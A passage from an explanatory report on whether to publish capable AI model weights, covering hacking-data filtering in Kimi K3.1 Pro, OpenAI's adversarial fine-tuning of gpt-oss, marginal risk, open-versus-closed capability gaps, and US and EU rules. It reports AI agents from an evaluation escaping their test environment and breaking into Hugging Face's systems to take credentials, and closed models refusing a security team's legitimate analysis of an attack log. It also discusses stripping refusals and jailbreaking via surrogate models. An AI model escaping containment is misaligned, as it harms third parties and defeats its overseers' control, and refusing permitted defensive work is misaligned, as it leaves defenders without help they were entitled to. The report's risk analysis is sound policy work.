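| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by 9.5 percentage points, which is the effect of the cuts. The released version fails twice as often as the other but still solves four out of five tasks.

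The cuts reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth. The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts. K3 was already a strong model. The US standards agency NIST found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the open model with the strongest hacking skills as of June 2026, on a different test. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement must have come from training that Moonshot didn't classify as hacking, presumably general programming and long tasks with software tools.

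The experiment isn't a full test of filtering, though. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. A model trained from scratch without the material might score lower, but it would probably still learn a good deal about hacking, because a model that can find and repair faults in large programs has many of the skills needed to exploit them.

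Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with others. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the most advanced existing models. By its own assessment, K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models, and the cuts also put it behind DeepSeek's open model, which the uncut version would have beaten. Moonshot's standard is modest, because it allows open models to become as dangerous as the closed ones were a few months earlier. Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison, which depends on an internal test.

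### Testing for misuse before release

Most developers of open models test whether their models refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing, because a determined attacker will modify the model before using it. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss by trying to make it as dangerous as possible.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, the means to collect specialised data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they rewarded the model for answering questions correctly with the help of a web browser, and added exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

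OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered gpt-oss would reach the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. No test measures this directly, so the researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered model was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

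In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

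The hacking training achieved almost nothing. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for reasons such as giving up too early or mismanaging its time. These are weaknesses in carrying out long tasks of any kind, and general training can fix them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gain in hacking after more general training suggests that such training has since fixed them. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

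OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI took this as evidence that the release would add little risk and published the weights.

The study is more thorough than anything comparable, but its result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that they didn't try to put the filtered biology documents back. They gave only gpt-oss the harmful training, so their comparison probably underestimates the other open models, and gpt-oss may have added even less risk than the scores suggest. They also warn against relying on such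 comparisons alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly better than the last.

There is no agreed way to test resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the details of the attack, and that trying every variation would take too much computing. Most studies of tampering use fine-tuning, and researchers haven't yet seriously tried other methods, such as merging models, against defences meant to resist it. A defence that passes today's tests may therefore fail against an attack they left out.

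### Staged release

A developer can also expand access gradually and watch how people use the model before publishing the weights. The simplest way is to run a trial with selected users or offer the model as a hosted service. The developer could even let customers fine-tune the hosted model without checking their data, and would learn what kinds of misuse to expect once the weights are public.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical options between open and closed release. In a split deployment, users download part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Users may also be able to reconstruct the missing part, which is easy if it is small, and nobody knows how much a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure hardware,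 but few users have it. A third option is to publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the key needed to prepare inputs. Current methods only work for models with tens of millions of weights, and the smallest LLaMA has about 7 billion.

Each of these arrangements protects the weights only while it lasts. Meta's restricted release of LLaMA lasted less than two weeks before the weights leaked. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left at most 12 days to notice problems. That is enough time to find an obvious fault, but probably not to learn how criminals would use the model. A limited first stage is also useful only if the developer is prepared to cancel the full release.

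### Which developers report tampering tests

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with its model, gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned training against tampering or a staged release.

Data filtering was more common. IBM devoted a section to safety-related data selection for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, Microsoft (Phi-4) and Nvidia (Nemotron Nano) each wrote about a paragraph on the subject, and Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) each wrote no more than three sentences. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and LLaDA-8B didn't mention it. *Deep Ignorance* found that removing documents from the first stage of training resists tampering, but some of these passages describe later safety training instead.

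A developer may have taken precautions without writing about them, and several companies publish separate filter models. But a business that wants to build on one of these chat models can't tell from the documentation how the model behaves after fine-tuning, so it has to test this itself. The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro. Those figures are more informative than most of what the survey found, but they describe only the model as Moonshot trained it, not what an attacker could turn it into.

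Casper and colleagues say private companies have limited incentives to do more, since safeguards cost money and a determined attacker can eventually undo any of them. Altered models are also hard to trace after release. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can erase the watermarks meant to identify it, and working out which models on a large hosting site descend from which would take millions of comparisons.

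## The arguments for and against releasing capable models

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so the main decision is whether to publish them at all. In July 2026 this question divided the AI industry. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within weeks, and the model came unexpectedly close to the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

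In an open letter on 24 July, dozens of technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open models (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models) and LMSYS (the group that made Vicuna). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI company that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

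Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good (Anthropic, 2026). But he wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's position, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

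### The case against release

The argument against releasing the most capable models has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
2. Anyone with modest skills can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor or block what people do with private copies.
4. The most capable models can give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or soon will.

If all four are true, releasing such a model creates a danger that its developer can't correct later. The July letter accepts most of this. It calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and grants that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

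The first three premises are also true of Vicuna, which few people would call dangerous, so the argument depends on how capable the model is. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger and colleagues objected only to releasing some highly capable models that they expected in the near future. They wrote, in a passage quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that open release had historically brought large net benefits for most software.

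A good reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agree that when one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, a competitor can release an equivalent one with hardly any testing. They conclude that developers need common standards that make each model's openness depend on how safe it has proved to be. These standards would have to cover China too, and Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective.

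A developer can't take back a published model, so wrongly publishing one is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. This is a strong reason to delay release long enough to test the model, but a weaker reason to withhold it indefinitely, because people go without its benefits for as long as the delay lasts.

Amodei's proposal is less neutral between open and closed models than it looks. A closed model can pass a safety test with its filters switched on, but an open model would have to pass with its refusals removed, because a criminal could use it that way. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open one fails and can't be released. The letter's signatories could reasonably see this as the kind of restriction they oppose, even though it wouldn't ban open models as a category.

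### The case for release

The letter's main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. More people can also look for flaws in an open model. The signatories add that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, since criminals can break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

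Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because the maker of a program can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user, though many organisations are slow to install it. The benefit to defenders therefore varies by field, and a model whose hacking skills are safe to release might still be unsafe because of its knowledge of biology.

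Researchers also have a good claim to open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) mentions that some of the institute's safety research requires them. But researchers can often study a weaker open model instead, or sometimes work with a closed one through secure access. The best argument for releasing the strongest models to researchers is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those models, and companies might not let outsiders look for it.

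Another argument for release is that if only a few companies control capable AI, they can set its price, decide who may use it and withdraw it from customers who depend on it. CSET quotes a statement in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered this a greater danger in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. Open models put pressure on prices. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scores three points below the leading closed model on a general index and costs 60% as much.

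But several of Mozilla's examples wouldn't require releasing a model near the frontier. They include speech models for the Māori language and a program that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves and is small enough to run on a phone. Hardly anyone proposes to restrict such models. Open release also spreads the use of AI more than its development. The companies that can afford to train a leading model still decide whether to publish the next one, and many potential users lack the hardware to run it.

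Privacy and control are more straightforward benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending its records to an AI company, and the model won't change or disappear if the developer changes its plans. A closed provider can promise confidentiality and stability, but the customer has to trust the promise. Existing open models already provide these benefits, so the case for releasing a stronger one depends on tasks the existing ones can't do.

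Finally, defenders of release argue that determined attackers have other means, such as jailbreaking a closed model, using an older open one or hiring an expert. This argument is convincing for an intelligence agency, but less so for an amateur who would give up if the work were difficult or expensive. Measuring how much a release helps either of them requires a comparison with what they could already do.

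### Marginal risk

This comparison is the idea behind marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues put at the centre of the debate in a 2024 paper on the social impact of open models. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The idea can be written as

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is withheld

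The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. The harm expected without it includes what people could do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. If a model explains how to make a poison but a library book explains it just as well, the release adds little risk. Any harm that defenders prevent with the new model should be subtracted from the harm expected with the release, so the marginal risk can be negative.

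The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon another developer will publish an equally capable one. If that will happen in four months, withholding the model prevents at most four months of additional misuse, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. But every developer can excuse a release by predicting that someone else will publish soon, and the prediction may come true because they all reason this way.

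The choice of baseline also affects the result. If ten releases each raise the expected harm by 5% over the previous level, together they raise it by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned of a similar problem when they compared gpt-oss with existing open models. A regulator could avoid it by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point.

An attacker can use an open model directly, use it as a surrogate for attacking a closed model, or attack a product built on it. The marginal risk of releasing a model may be quite different in each case.

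### One more surrogate

Attackers have many models to choose from as surrogates. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Vicuna, Llama and Qwen will remain available whatever developers decide now, so the baseline for judging a new release should include any attack that works with one of them, including the attacks developed on Qwen that still work on recent closed models.

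A new model adds to the risk only if it is a better surrogate than the existing ones, either because it is harder to break or because it resembles the target more closely. A model distilled from a closed one could therefore add more than an unrelated model of the same quality. But attackers can train their own imitations on a closed model's harmless answers, so publishing a distilled model mostly saves them the work of training one.

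Amodei writes that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale, and that many of these companies publish their weights. If that is right, partial imitations of the leading closed models are already public, and releasing another adds less. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique but want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. Amodei's main concern is competition with China, but a successful crackdown on distillation might also leave attackers with fewer good surrogates, though they could still collect the answers they needed on a smaller scale.

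One more surrogate model therefore seems to add little risk at present, except possibly when a company releases an open model closely related to its own closed one.

### One more foundation for products

The number of open models already available matters less when attackers target products built on a particular model. Each widely used open model lets attackers prepare attacks on their own copy and then use them against products built from it. Llama's weaknesses don't automatically carry over to products built on Kimi, so releasing Kimi can still put those products at risk even though Llama is already available.

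Without Kimi, however, most of those companies would build on another model, open or closed. If they all used the same closed model, one jailbreak might work on every product, although the host could fix it for all of them at once. The letter describes a few dominant closed models as "single points of failure". A new open model could reduce the harm from any one attack by spreading products across more models. It would increase the risk if it replaced safer models or led companies to use AI for sensitive tasks they would otherwise leave to people.

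### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk of direct misuse depends more on a model's ability. Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay:

lag = date of the comparison − date a closed model first reached the open model's score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag of open-weight models from an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model appeared. An estimate made just after a major open release therefore tends to look small.

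AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

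The research group Epoch AI has made similar estimates. Its *Open-weight models* lists several, including those in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
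| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and the newest result fits this pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after that model. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while open models have become better at hacking.

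*How far behind are open models?*, an AISI analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers tuned their models to them, or because the questions were in the training data. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Companies may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger.

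Models with equal scores can also differ in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. A closed model first completed the attack in April, so K3 was about three months behind if one success is enough, but it was still far less reliable than the best closed models.

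One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and failed attempts on a real one might set off alarms.

### Direct misuse as the gap narrows

Removing Vicuna's refusals did little to help criminals because the model contained little dangerous information. K3.1 Pro, by contrast, successfully attacked a simulated network in AISI's tests, and the testers didn't have to remove any refusals because the model refused none of their hacking tasks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

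Open models can already help attackers exploit real software too. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, had the open model GLM-5.3 try this with the Firefox web browser. It produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because human experts could already do this, much of the model's contribution is speed and a lower price. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

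How much harm comes from releasing capable models is still unclear. Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model in April 2026, had leaked. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of a great change. He expected open models to speed up the growth in attacks, not to cause a sudden jump.

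After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert largely stood by it but was now nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and fix them. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

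Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. A month without visible damage is weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons, or from criminals who need time to prepare. But it does count against predictions of immediate disaster, and people who make such predictions should say how long the quiet would have to last to change their minds.

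Estimates of K3.1 Pro's marginal risk depend on the test. DeepSeek's open model was slightly better at hacking in Moonshot's own comparison, which suggests the release added little. But K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, and that result suggests the release added something important. AISI's test is probably more relevant to long attacks carried out with little human help.

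### Does an attacker still need to break a closed model?

For most crimes that an open model can help with nearly as well as a closed one, an attacker doesn't need the closed model. An attacker who runs K3.1 Pro on rented machines has no AI company watching the requests, and doesn't have to repair a jailbreak whenever a provider blocks it. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

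An attacker with an easy target can use an open model, but one with a well-defended target still has a reason to jailbreak the best closed model. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted route for an attack. K3.1 Pro didn't complete that network. The testers had switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal would have to get past first.

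Some attackers may also find it more convenient to use a poorly protected closed service than to run a very large model themselves. In Timm and colleagues' test, for example, jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were easy to find.

The safeguards of closed models protect the public from a new capability roughly until open models gain it too. AISI describes this period as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Releasing a stronger open model shortens the period, and releasing a better closed model starts a new one.

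Surrogate attacks will remain useful even if the gap disappears, because some attackers want the files or money that a particular company's AI agent can access, and a model on their own computer can't provide those.

### Hugging Face's open model

A security breach in July 2026 tested several of these arguments in practice. AI agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were.

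The company's security team wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

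This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models. Closed models were unavailable for part of the urgent work, and the team had a strong reason to keep stolen credentials private. The attack also supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe. OpenAI had not released its weights, but its agents still harmed another company, which didn't learn who was responsible until OpenAI announced it.

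But GLM-5.2 was already public, and according to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was significantly less capable of hacking than the strongest closed American models. If it was good enough for the analysis, the case doesn't show that defenders need the most capable model to be open. The case also shows an open model helping to explain an attack after its discovery, which is easier than stopping one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

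Opponents of release can also cite the break-in. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, open models as capable as those behind the July attack could be released between November 2026 and February 2027. It might take longer, because at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. No company could shut down copies of an open model running around the world the way OpenAI can shut down agents on its own computers.

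Closed providers could also make their models easier for defenders to use. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusal to the limits of what the provider could verify, since the model was capable of the work. A provider that could confirm the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems might have allowed an exception. OpenMined is a non-profit developing technology for such checks, so it has an interest in this solution. The technology is still being tested. Defenders would also need to arrange access before an attack, while they have time to prove who they are.

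Hugging Face recommends that organisations choose and test a capable model in advance to run on their own machines. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Preparing a local model is compatible with seeking verified access to closed models, which would be especially valuable during the months when only closed models have a new capability. If those models refuse defenders' requests in that period, defenders lose much of their time to prepare.

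## Rules and company policies on releasing weights

Neither the United States nor the European Union forbids developers from publishing the weights of capable models. Since the LLaMA leak, American officials have mostly asked for information and advice, while the EU has added duties for developers of the largest models. Developers therefore still decide whether to release weights, and some have written down when they would keep them private.

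### From the LLaMA leak to the 2025 Action Plan

In June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks of sharing LLaMA, and complained that it had done little to stop the model from helping with crimes. One of their examples was a request for a message pretending to be from someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the message, as one would expect from a base model without refusal training. The letter had no legal force. In July Meta released Llama 2, this time under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

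President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report back within 270 days, but it didn't restrict their release. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, NTIA recommended monitoring the evidence rather than restricting open models immediately, but didn't rule out later restrictions. This was a reasonable position in 2024, when the best open models could do much less than those of 2026, but it depends on somebody continuing to monitor the evidence.

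President Trump revoked Biden's order within weeks of taking office in January 2025 and requested a new plan, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The resulting AI Action Plan, from July 2025, let developers choose between open and closed release and told the government to support open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models that August. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has done some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted by measuring the hacking skills of Chinese open models.

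In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies couldn't have exported these weights to countries such as China and Russia, and could have stored them elsewhere only under strict security. But WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule didn't control weights that a developer had published. A company barred from sending its weights to a customer in China could therefore have posted them online for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

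### The dispute over Chinese models

The only AI models the US government forced off the market in 2026 were closed. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

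The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that treating access to a model as an export is novel, and the legal question is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Whatever the courts decide, the order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the only servers. If Commerce had sent Moonshot or Meta the same letter about an open model, downloaded copies would have kept running.

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary programme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. ComplexDiscovery points out that the executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences.

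In August, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's AI risk review apparently leaves out open models. This is hard to confirm. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* that the administration still hadn't published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covers.

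MacCarthy wants the review to include open models and eventually become mandatory. A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, which is true but doesn't make the test more useful. A better reply is that the government could test open models with their refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

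The administration has made harsher threats against Chinese developers. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table". Moonshot had denied distillation the day before, and it published K3's weights five days after the threats. According to ComplexDiscovery, sanctions could restrict American dealings with a developer, while the Entity List mainly restricts what others may export to it. Either might make Moonshot's next model harder to build or sell, but would not remove K3 from computers that already have it. In September Lawfare still described sanctions as a possibility, along with making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

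A House report in November recommended that the government bar Chinese open models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would protect some important systems from flaws that an attacker can study in a downloaded Chinese model, but a contractor that switched to Llama would be exposed to Llama's flaws in the same way. The origin of the weights matters more for other risks, such as hidden behaviour that a developer may have trained into them.

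### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to both open and closed models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires them to publish a report about each new model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. They have to report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

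Under the law, giving others a model to modify or copy counts as releasing it, so developers who publish weights have the same duties as those who open a chat service. They don't need permission to publish. The law doesn't apply to most small open developers because they use far less computing power than the developers it covers.

New York came closer to restricting release. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models, who can't rely on filters or account suspensions to reduce the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

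### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets four basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two but must still meet the other two.

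Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify for this relief. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to sign a separate agreement. Vicuna's original licence would have failed this test. Kimi K3's probably fails too, because companies with high revenue need a separate agreement to resell the model as a service.

Developers also lose the relief if their model poses "systemic risk" under the act. The Commission can designate such a model, and the act presumes the risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test the models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft matters before publication but makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

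A rule of thumb gives a model's training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. LLaMA-13B, the base of Vicuna-13B, has 13 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. LLaMA-65B took about 5 × 10²³, or a twentieth. The threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, and it does so roughly, but the LMSYS and Stability AI models would have been far below it.

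A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can become responsible for it as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually requires the fine-tuning to use more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Vicuna's training took eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, which is 0.14% of the 135,168 used for LLaMA-13B, so LMSYS would have been far below the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a few hundred training steps would also be far below it, so this rule wasn't designed for tampering.

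The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this timetable. At that point the Commission was still reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

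### Points of control after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once a developer has lost control of the weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Possible chokepoints include the chips that train and run models, the websites and cloud services that distribute them, and the large organisations that use them.

In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that computing power is the only realistic thing to regulate, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. Restricting chips mostly affects models that don't exist yet. The restrictions are also imperfect if Kratsios was right that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips through a data centre in Thailand, though the Chinese embassy called his comments unfounded.

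Chips also limit who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 20 H100s. Those would cost around $500,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues used, so most attackers would have to rent them. A government could require cloud companies to check who rents that much hardware, but this wouldn't stop attackers from using small models. Hofer and colleagues prepared their attacks on Qwen3-4B, which fits on a home computer.

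MacCarthy puts more hope in the distributors. Someone who wants a banned model would normally download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American users because "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this to the argument against gun control, and thinks a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary people as other goods on the dark web.

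LLaMA's history supports both of them to some extent. Takedown requests removed at least one copy, but the torrent kept working. A ban would probably reduce casual misuse and would certainly deter most businesses, so it could greatly limit the number of products built on a dangerous model. It would do much less against a gang that needs only one copy. It would also take the model away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face team that relied on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July.

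Large users are the easiest to control, because governments can choose what their own agencies buy and what their contractors use. Several governments have already banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. CSIS attributes these bans to concern about how the company handles data. That concern disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own machines, but the model's vulnerabilities remain. A government could require agencies and contractors to test their products for these vulnerabilities, whichever country the model comes from.

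Courts could also have to decide whether a developer is negligent if its open model later enables a large attack. Mishcon de Reya raises this question and finds no precedent. Liability might make developers more careful before release, but it would do little to deter those that American or European courts can't reach.

### Control before publication

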